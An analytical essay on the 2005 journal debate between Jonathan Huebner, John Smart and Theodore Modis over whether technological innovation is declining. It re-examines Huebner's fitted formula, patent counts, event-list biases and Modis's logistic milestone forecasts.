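# The 2005 exchange between Jonathan Huebner, John Smart and Theodore Modis on whether innovation is declining

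## Huebner's paper and the replies it drew

In 2005 the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* published an exchange on whether technological innovation is declining. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, the physicist Jonathan Huebner (2005) disputed what he described as a general consensus that technology advances exponentially and will continue to do so into the distant future. He argued that the number of important new technologies per year, divided by world population, had peaked in 1873 and was now falling fast. He also estimated that humanity had already developed about 85 percent of the technology worth developing. Theodore Modis and John Smart wrote commentaries, and Huebner replied.

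Huebner earned his doctorate at Iowa State University in 1985 and then worked on navigation and aircrew-safety technology at the Naval Air Warfare Center in China Lake, California. He wrote the paper on innovation as a private project without funding, listed no institutional affiliation, and presented the conclusions as his own.

Modis is a physicist too. He did research at Brookhaven and CERN, then spent more than a decade at Digital Equipment Corporation, where he led a group of management consultants. He forecasts with the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises fastest halfway to its ceiling and then slows symmetrically. Smart was president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, a non-profit organisation in California, and according to Edge's *John Smart* he had started the website SingularityWatch.com in 1999. Like the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, he defends accelerating change,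 the view that technological progress speeds up over time. Modis had sat on the journal's advisory board since 1991, and Elon University's *One of 24 Metaverse Summit question-answer sets*, from a meeting in May 2006, lists Smart as a member of the journal's editorial advisory board.

The argument started before the paper was in print. Huebner submitted it in September 2004, and the journal accepted it the following January. On 2 June 2005 a MetaFilter post, also titled *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (stbalbach, 2005), linked to Smart's review of the paper on the website Acceleration Watch. A month later, with the paper still forthcoming, a *New Scientist* article, *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005), included remarks by Huebner, Smart and Modis. The Zenodo record of Huebner's *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005) gives its publication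 date as 1 October 2005, and the paper appears on pages 980 to 986 of the journal's volume 72. Modis's commentary, *Discussion of Huebner Article* (2005), is dated 30 September. That autumn *Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005), a short piece in the magazine *Reason*, summarised Huebner's case and Smart's objections for general readers.

In the *New Scientist* interviews, Smart told Adler that he accepted Huebner's findings but thought innovation was passing from people to machines, where chroniclers no longer notice it. Modis agreed that exponential growth cannot last but thought the peak was in the present, with as much change ahead as behind. The one-sentence abstract of Modis's commentary also includes the point that the people who produce innovations are a shrinking percentage of the world's population. It is unclear from the wording whether this is his own argument or his summary of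 Huebner's, but it is more likely his own, because Huebner's paper contains no such argument.

### Why a limit implies a bell curve

Huebner begins with two kinds of limit on technology. Some inventions, such as a perpetual motion machine, are impossible under the laws of physics. Others are possible but would never pay for themselves, such as a canal across the continental United States from the Pacific to the Atlantic. The paper concerns the economic limit, meaning the total of technology worth developing, because he expects humanity to reach it before the physical one.

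To measure how fast people are using up that total, Huebner defines the rate of innovation as the number of important technological developments per year per billion people. He knows that "important" is subjective, but defends the measure with an analogy from economics. If economists had only a list of the world's important products, without prices, products per person would be a cruder indicator than GDP per person, but still useful as long as whoever drew up the list had applied the same standard throughout.

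In a world with a constant population and a fixed amount of technology worth having, the rate of innovation is close to zero at the dawn of civilisation, because there is little to build on. It rises as each invention makes others possible and peaks halfway to the limit. The remaining technology then becomes harder to find, so the rate falls towards zero but never reaches it. Plotted over time, the rate forms a bell curve. If there is no limit, or the limit is too distant to matter, the growing base of technology keeps making people more productive inventors, and the rate rises exponentially. In both cases, wars, education, economic cycles, religion, forms of government and the supply of raw materials make the rate deviate from its ideal curve.

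The shape of the historical record should therefore distinguish the two possibilities, but only if nothing else could have made the curve fall for a century. Huebner was aware of this, and one of the questions at the end of his paper is whether the twentieth-century decline has some other cause.

### The count and the fitted formula

Huebner took his count from the event list in *The History of Science and Technology* (2004), a reference book by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. It has 8,583 dated entries, and he kept the 7,198 that fall after the Dark Ages, which he takes to end in the mid-fifteenth century. Averaged by decade, the rate is highest around 1845. It dips during both world wars and falls over the twentieth century despite better schooling, major advances in science and the invention of the computer. The twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth, but population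 grew by a larger proportion. He concluded that the average person found it harder to develop a new technology in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth. He also measured the rate of invention, defined as patents granted each year to US residents divided by US population, and found that it peaked in 1916.

He considered dividing innovations by population a conservative way to measure the decline. Between 1900 and 2000, world population grew 3.77-fold, from 1.625 to 6.12 billion, while world GDP per head grew 9.62-fold. By his calculation, dividing by GDP per head instead makes the decline 2.55 times steeper. Dividing by education spending would probably also show a steeper decline, since that spending rose in the United States from 3.3 percent of GDP around 1950 to 7.7 percent around 2002.

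The simple bell assumes a constant population, so the next step was to correct for growth. The ordinary bell curve, or Gaussian, is

r = (k/σ) · exp{−(t − μ)² / 2σ²}

where r is the rate of innovation, t the year, μ the year at the centre of the bell, σ its width in years and k a constant that sets the scale; exp{x} means the number e raised to the power x. Huebner reasoned that a larger population makes the bell higher and narrower. He therefore let σ shrink as population grows, in proportion to P^(−k2), where P is world population in billions. Substituting this into the first equation and renaming the constants gives the formula he fitted:

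r = k1 · P^k2 · exp{−k3 [P^k2 (t − μ)]²}

He fitted the constants to the yearly counts from 1453 to 2003 by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between curve and data. The results were k1 = 15.11, k2 = 0.3078, k3 = 0.00001732 and μ = 1832. The first constant is the rate at the centre of the bell for a population of one billion. The second governs the effect of population, so that doubling it makes the bell about 24 percent higher. The third sets the width, giving a σ of about 170 years for one billion people and 96 years for 6.4 billion.

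If the population grew steadily from 1.2 billion in 1850 to 1.625 billion in 1900, it was about 1.38 billion in 1873, and 1.38 to the power 0.3078 is 1.104. The front of the formula is then 15.11 × 1.104, or 16.7. Inside the square brackets, 1.104 times the 41 years since 1832 is 45.3, which squares to about 2,050. Multiplying this by k3 gives 0.0355, and e to the power −0.0355 is 0.965. The rate for 1873 is therefore 16.7 × 0.965, or 16.1 events per year per billion people. For 2004, with 6.4 billion people, the front of the formula rises to 26.8, but the exponential factor falls to 0.20, so the rate is 5.4.

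| Year | World population (billions) | Events per year per billion people | Events per year in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 0.545 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| 1873 | 1.38 | 16.1 | 22 |
| 1980 | 4.45 | 9.2 | 41 |
| 2004 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 34 |
| 2024 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 23 |

The 2024 entry uses a population in line with the projections of the time and comes to 2.96 before rounding. With the actual 2024 population of 8.1 billion, it would be 2.8.

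The curve peaks in 1873, although μ is 1832, because population was growing, and for four decades the rising factor P^k2 outweighed the falling exponential. The same formula gives 15.9 for 1850 and 15.8 for 1900, so the rate stays within about 2 percent of its maximum for half a century. The fitted curve has an exact peak, but it dates the historical peak only loosely.

### From the curve to 85 percent

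Multiplying the rate by the population gives the number of events per year, shown in the last column of the table. Huebner adds these numbers up over all time, past and future, and takes the sum as the economic limit of technology. The level of technology in a given year is the percentage of this sum accumulated by then. By this calculation the level was 85 percent in 2004 and would reach 90 percent in 2018 and 95 percent in 2038.

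Huebner does not give the total number of events, but one can calculate it from his constants and a population series. If population levels off at about 9 billion after 2050, the total is roughly 8,600. About 7,300 events fall before 2004, about 430 between 2004 and 2018, and about 420 between 2018 and 2038, which agrees with his percentages to within one percentage point. That leaves fewer than 500 events of this importance after 2038.

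Huebner's calculation does not examine which technologies would be worth developing. His limit is the area under a bell curve, with the left side and peak taken from the data and the right-hand tail from the assumption that the curve is a bell. Oddly, the formula also makes the total depend on population. For a constant population of any size, the area under the per-person curve is about 6,400 events per billion people, so two billion people would have twice as much technology to discover as one billion. The number of worthwhile inventions might grow somewhat with the size of the market, but Huebner gives no argument for this, and his account of a fixed limit that people approach faster or slower seems to need a total that does not depend on how many people are looking.

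For comparison he fitted an exponential curve to the same level of technology over the years from 1453 to 1873 and extended it forward:

L = 1.960 × 1.006963^(T − 1452)

where L is the level in year T, as a percentage of the economic limit. This is growth of 0.7 percent a year, a doubling every century. The two curves stay close for a surprisingly long time. In 2004 the exponential stands at 90 percent, against 85 for the model with a limit. Only later do they part for good, with 114 percent against 95 in 2038. Huebner explains the long agreement by population, whose growth rate kept rising until 1963 and made up for the falling output per person. So the running total of inventions, taken alone, gave little reason in 2004 to prefer a limit to exponential growth. The case rests on the rate per person.

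### What "Dark Ages level" means

Most attention went to 2024, when the fitted curve drops below three events per year per billion people, the highest rate Huebner found for the Dark Ages. He called this the "dark ages point" in his interview with Adler, and the article opened by announcing that a new dark age was fast approaching.

The comparison concerns only output per person. At three important developments per billion people a year, a medieval world of some 350 million would produce about one a year. On the same curve, the world of 2024 produces 23, slightly more than in 1873, when the rate per person peaked. Huebner told Adler, "I'm certainly not predicting that the dark ages will reoccur in 2024". He does ask in his paper whether the level of technology might one day reach a maximum and then decline as it did in the Dark Ages, but his model cannot show such a decline because it treats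 the level of technology as a running total, which can only rise.

Two other statements in the press went further than the paper. Adler derived the 85 percent from the point where the extrapolated curve reaches zero, and Bailey wrote of a technological dead end by the middle of the century. But the curve never reaches zero, and in 2050 it still gives about 11 events a year, with the level of technology at 96 percent.

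Huebner was somewhat cautious about dates. He wrote that the data contain unknown uncertainties, that he did not mean to predict precisely when the rate would reach a particular level, and that he used 2024 to show how rapid the decline was. Yet in both the abstract and the text, he gave 2018 and 2038 without any margin of error.

### The tree, and the limit of the brain

Asked why innovation would be declining, Huebner told Adler that technology grows like a tree, an analogy that is not in his paper. In his analogy, the trunk and major branches are whole fields, such as transportation or energy generation, and inventors today are filling in the twigs and leaves. "My feeling is we've discovered most of the major branches", he said. The fitted curve cannot test this idea, because the count weights every entry equally, whether it opened a field or refined one.

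The paper itself allows for a different explanation, that the limit people are approaching may lie in the human brain. Huebner writes that people, for the first time in history, receive far more information than they can process, and that sending them more at random will not make them more inventive. He suggests that the rate of innovation might rise again with technologies that filter and prioritise information, ways of improving the brain's capacity, artificial intelligence, or a genetically engineered organism of high intelligence. He concludes by attributing the decline to an economic limit or a limit of the brain, without choosing between them.

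How to interpret the projections depends largely on which explanation is right. If worthwhile inventions are running out, better minds would only get through the remainder sooner. If the limit is the human brain, there may be plenty left to invent, and people have already developed 85 percent of only what they can invent unaided.

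## Whether the event list and the patent record show a decline

Huebner measured innovation with an event list that Bunch and Hellemans had compiled as a reference book. Kurzweil told Adler that this was an "arbitrary list" with no basis as a measure of innovation, so the results could not mean anything. Eric Drexler, who developed some of the key ideas of nanotechnology, agreed and proposed tracking particular capabilities instead, such as the speed of transport, the bandwidth of data channels and the cost of computation. He said that some of these had followed exponential trends and some had not.

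### How a chronicler can create a peak

The way entries are selected can make an event list show a decline in innovation that did not happen. Suppose a historian writing a one-volume history raises the standard for inclusion as the number of candidates grows, so that every year gets about the same space. The number of entries per year then stays level however much people invent, and dividing it by a growing population gives a falling rate. Given the population growth of the twentieth century, a list with the same number of entries each year would show the rate of innovation falling by 73 percent between 1900 and 2000, even if the average person had become no less inventive.

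The real list is less even than that. On Huebner's fitted curve, the number of events rises from 22 a year in 1873 to 34 in 2004. To keep the rate at its 1873 level, Bunch and Hellemans would have needed about 103 entries for 2004 alone. They were writing a general history, and they probably would not have given recent years three times the space even if they thought the material was there.

Authors writing in 2004 also could not know which developments of the 1990s would matter. This lack of hindsight could explain much of the curve's later fall, though not why it turns down in the 1870s. The fitted rate was still 13.1 in 1950, so more than 70 percent of the decline between 1873 and 2004 comes after that year, in the period the authors could judge with the least hindsight.

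Smart questioned what chroniclers count as an event. According to Bailey, Smart pointed out that a list may count the automobile as one major innovation, although a Model T and a Toyota Prius use very different technologies. In a passage of his review that a reader quoted on MetaFilter, Smart argued that people who already have enough housing and transport now pursue innovation in areas such as social interaction, status and entertainment, where it is hardest to quantify. If so, any list of devices and discoveries misses more innovation as societies grow richer. The argument is plausible, but it cannot show that innovation per person is rising, because nobody has counted the missing items.

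Huebner had anticipated the complaint about subjectivity with his condition that the compilers apply one standard throughout. He also thought any error ran in the opposite direction, because a larger share of the recent entries are improvements to existing technology. The space shuttle, for example, has 37 separate entries between 1981 and 2003. The first mission demonstrated something new, but some people might call the later ones marginal improvements and object to including them as double counting. Deleting all the minor improvements, he wrote, would make the rate fall even faster.

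He did not make that deletion, and the shuttle entries alone make little difference, since they account for only about 4 percent of the roughly 900 events that the fitted curve implies for those 23 years. The example also weakens his main defence. If Bunch and Hellemans gave repeated shuttle flights their own entries but passed over comparable repetitions in earlier centuries, they did not apply one standard throughout. This inconsistency raises the recent count, which helps Huebner, but other inconsistencies, perhaps larger ones, could lower it.

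### Other lists

If the list were arbitrary in Kurzweil's sense, other compilers should arrive at a different curve. The psychologist Michael Woodley compared Huebner's series with others in 2012. According to the Adam Smith Institute's article *Are we innovating less?*, he found a correlation of 0.865 with a series from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*, which measures contributions to science and the arts partly by the space encyclopaedias give to individuals. The correlation was 0.853 with an index that a researcher named Gary published in 1993, using Isaac Asimov's *Chronology of Science and Discovery*. (A correlation of 1 means two series move together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.) Woodley's third comparison reused Bunch and Hellemans's own numbers but divided them by the population of developed countries, so it tests the choice of divisor and not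 the list.

These results make it hard to argue that Huebner's curve comes from the quirks of one book, but they do not rule out a bias that the compilers share. Murray, Asimov, and Bunch and Hellemans all compiled their lists in the late twentieth century or just after it, had limited space, and relied on earlier writers' judgements of what was important. If chroniclers generally give less credit to recent work, or to work by large teams, their lists will agree with each other even though they are wrong.

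The correlations are also weaker evidence of the decline than they seem, because much of the variation over the five centuries comes from the long rise between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries. Two lists that both show this rise can correlate strongly even if they differ afterward. Murray's survey ends in 1950, so it cannot confirm the steepest part of the decline Huebner reports.

In *The social and scientific temporal correlates of genotypic intelligence*, Woodley (2012) proposed that changes in the genetic component of intelligence drove innovation. His estimates of that component rise from 1455 to 1850 and fall afterwards, and they correlate with the innovation rates at 0.876 and 0.866. But psychologists only began testing IQ in the twentieth century, so the earlier values are not measurements. Any two series that rise until about 1850 and then fall will correlate strongly, even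 if they are unrelated.

No one appears to have extended Huebner's count to 2024, the year for which he projected the Dark Ages rate. The closest thing to a new test is *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* by Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026). They used large language models to find English Wikipedia articles that describe technological innovations and to extract each innovation's date and country. After removing duplicates and inventions that never worked, they had 54,079 innovations, more than six times as many as in Bunch and Hellemans's book. Their list stops at 1999 because Wikipedia may not yet cover later innovations fully. Huebner left no such gap and counted events up to the year before Bunch and Hellemans's book came out.

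In the new data, innovations per person in the United States rise steadily for more than two centuries, including the period in which Huebner finds a decline. Several European countries look more like his curve. The British rate was very high during and after the First Industrial Revolution and has stagnated since, and the German and French rates fell after the Second World War. Buera and colleagues also find a large increase in innovations per person worldwide over the very long run, but this doesn't show whether the world rate fell after 1873. It could have fallen while the American rate rose, since population grew fastest in countries with few recorded innovations.

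Wikipedia is likely biased too, probably in the opposite direction from a printed history. Its volunteers began writing in 2001, have no page limit, and can easily find material on recent products. Buera and colleagues checked whether the list favours English-speaking countries by comparing it with patent applications, and found no systematic sign of this. But a comparison between countries in the late twentieth century cannot show whether Wikipedia covers the twentieth century more generously than the nineteenth. The two lists therefore leave the historical question open, though they do show that the American rise, at least, appears when compilers have more room.

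### The patent count after 1999

Patents seemed to let Huebner avoid the problem of selection. He called the patent a basic unit of technology and noted that the Patent Office issues a precise number each year, whereas the number of innovations depends on someone's judgement. Because his rate of invention covers only the United States, it also leaves out people in poor, fast-growing countries who contribute little to new technology. His graph shows the rate as ten-year averages, the last for 1990–1999.

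Smart counted the patents again, using the same general sources as Huebner but different Patent Office tables. In a passage of his review that the first commenter on MetaFilter quoted, he wrote that patents per person were "back up to 95% of the 1914 peak". Smart did not know why Huebner's graph had no later data. Huebner's paper, which Huebner finished before Smart's review, does mention a "noticeable upswing" in the final decade. Huebner argued that the series as a whole still resembled a bell curve more than an exponential one, and he took this as additional evidence of an economic limit.

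The Patent Office's figures can be used to check both men's claims. USPTO's *U.S. Patent Activity* (2008) lists the number of patents for inventions, designs and plants in each year, and how many went to foreign residents. Subtracting the foreign patents from the total leaves those of US residents, and dividing by the Census Bureau's population estimates gives the rate of invention. The 2020 count comes from FRED's *U.S. Granted Patents* (2021), a Patent Office series published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. This series also includes reissued patents, but its count for 2005 differs from the one in *U.S. Patent Activity* by only 135.

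| Year | Patents to US residents | US population (millions) | Patents per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | 37,019 | 99.1 | 374 |
| 1916 | 41,884 | 102.0 | 411 |
| 1985 | 43,174 | 237.9 | 181 |
| 1999 | 93,759 | 279.0 | 336 |
| 2005 | 82,427 | 295.5 | 279 |
| 2020 | 183,147 | 331.5 | 552 |

Huebner's averaging hid much of the recovery. The mean for 1990–1999 is about 257 per million, or 72 percent of the mean for 1910–1919, but the annual rate had reached 336 by 1999. Smart's figure of about 95 percent seems a little high. The best year between 1999 and his review was 2001, at 345 per million, which is 92 percent of the 1914 rate and 84 percent of the actual peak in 1916. He may have compared a single recent year with the ten-year average for the 1910s, which does give about 95 percent.

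The disagreement is now out of date because the rate passed its 1916 level in 2012 and was 34 percent above it by 2020. Design patents do not account for the increase, since FRED lists 164,572 patents for inventions alone in 2020, or 496 per million people. Grants have fallen since then. StatNano's *Total patents in USPTO*, which uses a somewhat broader count, lists 196,443 American patents in 2020 and 164,569 in 2025. The 2025 figure is about 480 per million people, or about 450 when scaled down to match the official count for 2020, so the rate is still above the 1916 peak.

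The patent rate has climbed back above its earlier maximum, which a bell curve does not do, so the patent record no longer supports Huebner's limit. His date for the peak was also less secure than it looked. The same table lists 397 patents per million in 1885 and 393 in 1932, which is closer to an uneven plateau half a century long than to the top of a bell.

### What a patent count measures

Americans in 2020 were not necessarily a third more inventive than their great-grandparents, because the number of grants depends partly on how the Patent Office works. In 1979, when the office lacked the money to print patents, grants for inventions fell by 26 percent while applications fell by less than half a percent. In 1998 grants rose by 32 percent and applications by 13 percent. Grants fell by 12 percent in 2005, the year the journal published Huebner's paper, although applications rose by 9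 percent. Grants recovered completely the following year.

Changes in the law have had longer effects. For more than forty years before 1836, the United States did not examine applications for novelty, so the early part of Huebner's series counts something different from the rest. In the mid-twentieth century, federal courts often struck patents down, which made them less valuable. In 1982 Congress created a specialised appeals court, which upheld patents more readily. Courts also became more willing to allow patents on software. These changes probably exaggerate both the fall before 1985 and the rise after it, though it is hard to say by how much.

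Firms' patenting habits changed too, especially in electronics. A single device can involve thousands of patented components and methods, and companies build large portfolios partly to have something to bargain with if a competitor sues. According to Naked Capitalism's *Competition From China Reduced Innovation in the US* (2017), the computer and electronics sector raised its share of US patents from 10 percent in 1975 to 35 percent in 2007 and accounted for almost all the growth in corporate patents during the 1990s. The share of chemicals and petroleum fell from 27 to 10 percent. The upswing that Huebner noted and Smart emphasised therefore came largely from one sector, where a patent often covers a smaller part of a product than in chemicals.

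Counting only patents granted to US residents leaves out a growing share of US patents. Foreign residents received 8 percent of them in 1916 and 49 percent in 2007. The US-resident count can describe American inventors, but whether it rises or falls, it is weak evidence about a worldwide limit on innovation.

The rise in patents since 1985 may be a product of law and corporate strategy, which limits how much it supports Smart's side. This limits Huebner's case equally, because if law and strategy produced the rise, they may also have produced part of the earlier fall.

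### Are recent patents less disruptive?

A more recent argument for decline accepts that patents have multiplied and questions what is in them. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published a study in *Nature* of 3.9 million patents and 45 million papers. Skeptic's *The Waning of Scientific Innovation* described the result as a claimed drop in innovation of at least 90 percent, but what the study measured was the average disruptiveness of a patent or paper, by looking at how later work cites it. If later inventors cite a patent without citing the earlier patents it built on, it has displaced its predecessors. If they cite both, it has only added to them. The score is

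D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later patents that cite only the patent in question, b the number that cite both it and its predecessors, and c the number that cite only the predecessors. It runs from −1 to 1.

The score depends on a complete list of a patent's predecessors. If a database contains none of them, b and c are zero, and any patent that later inventors cite gets the maximum score of 1. In *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* (2023, revised February 2026), Macher, Rutzer and Weder attribute most of the measured decline in patent scores to the *Nature* study's omission of citations to patents from before 1976. A patent from 1980 built mostly on those earlier patents, so the omission tends to inflate its score, while a patent from 2010 loses far fewer of its predecessors. Average scores would therefore fall between 1980 and 2010 even if inventors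 had not changed.

Even without the correction, the *Nature* study does not show that the number of breakthroughs fell. Park, Leahey and Funk found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant while the total number of works grew. This is still a decline by Huebner's per-person measure, because the population grew.

Missing citations cannot affect a measure based on the wording of patents. Aakash Kalyani, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, used such a measure to study why patents have multiplied without faster productivity growth. Conversable Economist's *Why aren't more patents leading to more productivity?* (2024) explains that he distinguishes creative patents from "me-too" ones by the share of their two-word technical phrases that appear in no earlier patent. By this measure, the average patent has become much less creative. This is probably better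 evidence for a decline in quality than the citation scores, but as the stock of earlier patents grows, fewer two-word phrases remain unused, so inventors may score lower even when their ideas are as new as before.

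## How near the limit is: Modis's logistic view

Even with a complete and unbiased list of events, a researcher would still have to choose what to divide the count by. Huebner divided by the world's whole population, most of whom never try to develop a technology. Modis's one-sentence abstract concerns a decline in the share of people who do.

### People, money or research effort

The argument about a shrinking share of innovative people is probably Modis's own, since it would weaken Huebner's conclusion. Huebner notes that this share varies over time but doesn't say it is falling.

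Suppose a world of 1 billion people has 10 million innovators, who produce 20 important developments a year. Later it has 4 billion people and 20 million innovators, who produce 40. The rate of innovation has halved, from 20 to 10 developments a year per billion people, because the innovators' share of the population has fallen from 1 percent to half a percent. Inventing has not become harder, since every million innovators still produce two developments a year.

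This pattern partly holds in the real world. Buera and colleagues find that innovation is far more concentrated than population, and that through much of history a single continent or a few countries produced over half of the world's innovations. Population growth elsewhere therefore increases the population Huebner divides by but adds little to his count of innovations.

This is unlikely to explain the whole decline, however. On Huebner's fitted curve, the number of events per year rose by only 55 percent between 1873 and 2004. If output per innovator stayed constant, the number of innovators also rose by only 55 percent, even though universities, engineering professions and industrial laboratories spread across much of the world during that period. The explanation could still hold if an innovator were defined as someone whose work ends up on the list, but then output per innovator would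 be constant almost by definition.

Huebner thought dividing by population erred in the other direction, because dividing by GDP per head instead makes the decline 2.55 times steeper. But population is a total and GDP per head is an average, so the two are different kinds of measure. If there were a second world identical to ours, the two worlds together would have twice the events and twice the people, but the same GDP per head. Events per person would not change, while events divided by GDP per head would double, although nobody had become more inventive. A consistent comparison uses total GDP, which grew about 36-fold over the century on Huebner's figures and makes the decline 9.62 times steeper than population does.

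This seems to help Huebner even more, but GDP is a poor measure of the effort people put into inventing. People are richer partly because of earlier inventions. If the rate of innovation had held steady throughout the century, events per dollar of GDP would still have fallen by 90 percent. Education spending is a better measure, since schooling makes some people more capable of inventing. Huebner reports that American education spending per head rose 6.12-fold in real terms between about 1950 and 2002, but most of that money did not go to training inventors.

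Economists have since tried research effort as a more direct divisor, defining research productivity as the growth that a given amount of research yields. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported a substantial decline in research productivity in the United States over the previous 40 years. The economists Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund then replicated the result for China and Germany, using firm-level data spanning three decades. In their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Is research productivity declining in China and Germany?* (2020), they conclude that diminishing returns in producing ideas are a global phenomenon. The two studies cover only three countries, though these include the largest economies. Kalyani's later finding that the average patent has become less creative is consistent with a decline in research productivity.

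Huebner was probably right that dividing by population does not exaggerate how much harder innovation has become, at least for recent decades. But a fall in research productivity does not show that technology is nearing a limit. If every thousand researchers always add ten inventions a year, they increase a stock of 1,000 inventions by 1 percent a year, but a stock of 10,000 by only 0.1 percent. Their productivity, measured as percentage growth, falls by nine tenths even though technology has no limit in this example.

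### Two curves and their peaks

Huebner and Modis both expected growth to slow, but they placed the present at very different points on the curve. On a logistic curve, the speed of growth is

dL/dt = αL(1 − L)

where L is the share of the ceiling reached so far, t is time and α is a constant. The factor L is there because growth builds on what already exists, and the factor 1 − L because the remaining room shrinks. Halfway to the ceiling, L(1 − L) is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, its highest possible value. At 85 percent it is 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.13, so growth is about half as fast as at the peak.

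Modis told Adler that the world was at the peak of its rate of change, with as much change ahead as behind, which describes the halfway point of a logistic curve. With Huebner's 85 percent, the amount still ahead is less than a fifth of the amount behind.

Huebner's own model is not logistic. In it, the rate per person peaks in 1873, but the total number of events per year keeps rising until around 1979, when it reaches its maximum of about 41. By then the rate per person is falling by about 1.7 percent a year, and population growth of the same size offsets the decline. From 1970 to 1990 the total stays within 3 percent of the maximum.

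One can also calculate what share of the economic limit Huebner's model had reached at each stage, and compare its speed with that of a logistic curve at the same level.

| Year | Level of technology | Events per year | Speed as a share of the peak, Huebner's model | Speed as a share of the peak, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 36% | 22 | 54% | 92% |
| 1920 | 50% | 28 | 68% | 100% |
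| 1979 | 74% | 41 | 100% | 77% |
| 2004 | 85% | 34 | 83% | 51% |

Population growth makes Huebner's curve lopsided. On a logistic curve, total events peak halfway to the limit, but population growth moves the peak to about three quarters of the way. After that the total falls quickly, because less remains to be invented and there are more people to invent it.

In 2002 Modis had dated the fastest growth to about 1990, only about a decade after the peak in Huebner's total, so the two men nearly agreed on when the world as a whole was changing fastest. They disagreed about how much change was left, which neither could observe. Huebner inferred it from the right-hand side of a bell curve that narrows as population grows, and Modis from the symmetry of the logistic curve.

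They did agree that exponential growth could not last. Modis told Adler that he also did not expect "an imminent drying up of innovation", and he foresaw a long, slow decline mirroring the earlier rise. Adler's article includes Huebner's reply to Smart but no reply to Modis.

Huebner defended the idea of a limit again the following year, against the futurist Joseph Coates. The 2006 index of *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* lists Coates's "A visible end to innovation" at page 903, a piece by Huebner at page 906 and Coates's "Mea culpa? No" at page 912. Huebner's piece was up to six pages long, almost the length of his original paper. Coates's second title suggests that he withdrew nothing, but titles and page numbers are not enough to establish what either man argued. The same volume included an essay by Robert Ayres on the end of exponential growth and a discussion of Kurzweil's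 book *The Singularity Is Near*, with contributions from Modis and Coates.

### Modis's milestones

Modis had published the evidence for his view in the same journal three years before the exchange. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he took 302 dates from 13 lists of major events since the big bang and grouped them into 28 milestones. The last milestone combined the Internet with the sequencing of the human genome.

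Modis wanted to know how much complexity each milestone had added to the world. He conceded that nobody has a satisfactory definition of complexity or a practical way to measure it, so he estimated it indirectly. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all the milestones are equally important, it follows that

ΔC = I / ΔT

where ΔC is the complexity a milestone adds, I the importance they all share and ΔT the number of years until the next one. A milestone that the world follows up after 50 years therefore adds twice as much complexity as one it follows up after 100. The estimate contains no information about the milestones except their dates.

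He fitted two curves to these values, an exponential and the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic curve. He used the number of each milestone instead of its calendar year because the dates crowd together towards the present. The logistic version fitted better, with a confidence level of 70 percent against 30 percent for the exponential. The confidence level is the chance of finding at least this much scatter if the curve is correct, so 30 percent does not rule out the exponential.

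The two candidates differ mainly over the last few milestones, where the evidence is thinnest. Of the 12 lists by other people, only Carl Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and Modis considered its recent dates too coarse. He added his own list partly to fill this gap. Milestones from the last hundred years often appeared on only one list, so he could not calculate an error from the spread of dates and assigned them the average error instead. The apparent slowdown therefore depends heavily on his own choice of recent events and on error bars that he called arbitrary.

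Modis also argued from common sense against the exponential fit. In that fit, each gap between milestones is 47 percent as long as the one before, so all future milestones would arrive within 26 years, the last of them days apart. This is a good argument against that curve, but Modis did not test ordinary exponential growth, in which a quantity doubles at a fixed interval. Such growth never fits endless change into a finite time. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* explains that one can interpret the same milestones as the first half of a logistic curve or as a sequence that ends in a singularity.

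A reviewer pointed Modis to another list, 13 "critical transitions" compiled by Richard Coren, and a logistic fit to these put the midpoint around 1860. Modis called this exceptionally good agreement with his own date of 1990, given how few points Coren had, though he added that it must be fortuitous. The two dates are close on a scale of 15 billion years, but the 130 years between them is more than the gap between Huebner's peak of 1873 and Modis's of 1990, and 1860 is closer to Huebner's.

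### His warnings about S-curves

Two years after the exchange, Modis (2007) described what can go wrong with such fits in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*. He estimated that he had made at least 15,000 of them. The most relevant problem here is that the fitted ceiling tends to be too low. A fitting program flattens the curve as early and as low as the data allow, and noisy data allow a wider range of curves. Modis tries to compensate by fitting several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. Even so, his forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later.

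He considered that error acceptable. When the data cover about half of the curve and each point is uncertain by 10 percent, the ceiling can be wrong by 20 percent in either direction, with 95 percent confidence. Huebner fitted a different curve, but if his limit were also 20 percent too low, the level of technology in 2004 would have been 71 percent of the limit instead of 85 percent.

Modis's forecast is more exposed to this bias than Huebner's. Modis's data stop near the middle of the curve, and the uncertainty about the choice of milestones and their importance surely exceeds 10 percent. Underestimating the ceiling also puts the midpoint too early, so the world can appear to be at its peak when it is still well short of it.

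Modis also wrote that a forecaster needs a good reason to expect logistic growth, namely something that multiplies and competes for a limited resource. A good fit over a large section of the curve can substitute for that reason. In the 2002 article, the thing that multiplies is complexity, and the limited resource is the total complexity the world will eventually accumulate. But the dispute is about whether such a total exists and how large it is. The fit can't substitute for a reason either when the data cover only the rising half of the curve.

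### The forecast since 2002

The 2002 fit put the next three milestones around 2038, 2083 and 2152. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, Modis (2020) gave 2033 for the first. The five-year difference appears to come from counting the predicted 38-year gap from 1995, the date of the Internet milestone. The exponential curve, also counted from 1995, predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018. Modis had seen none of them, which he took as confirmation that the idea of a singularity was unnecessary.

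In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) identified the next milestone as the emergence of AI, which he dated to 2023 and ranked with the Internet. That is ten years earlier than the logistic forecast and 15 years later than the exponential one. Only the exponential curve had predicted a whole series of further milestones by then.

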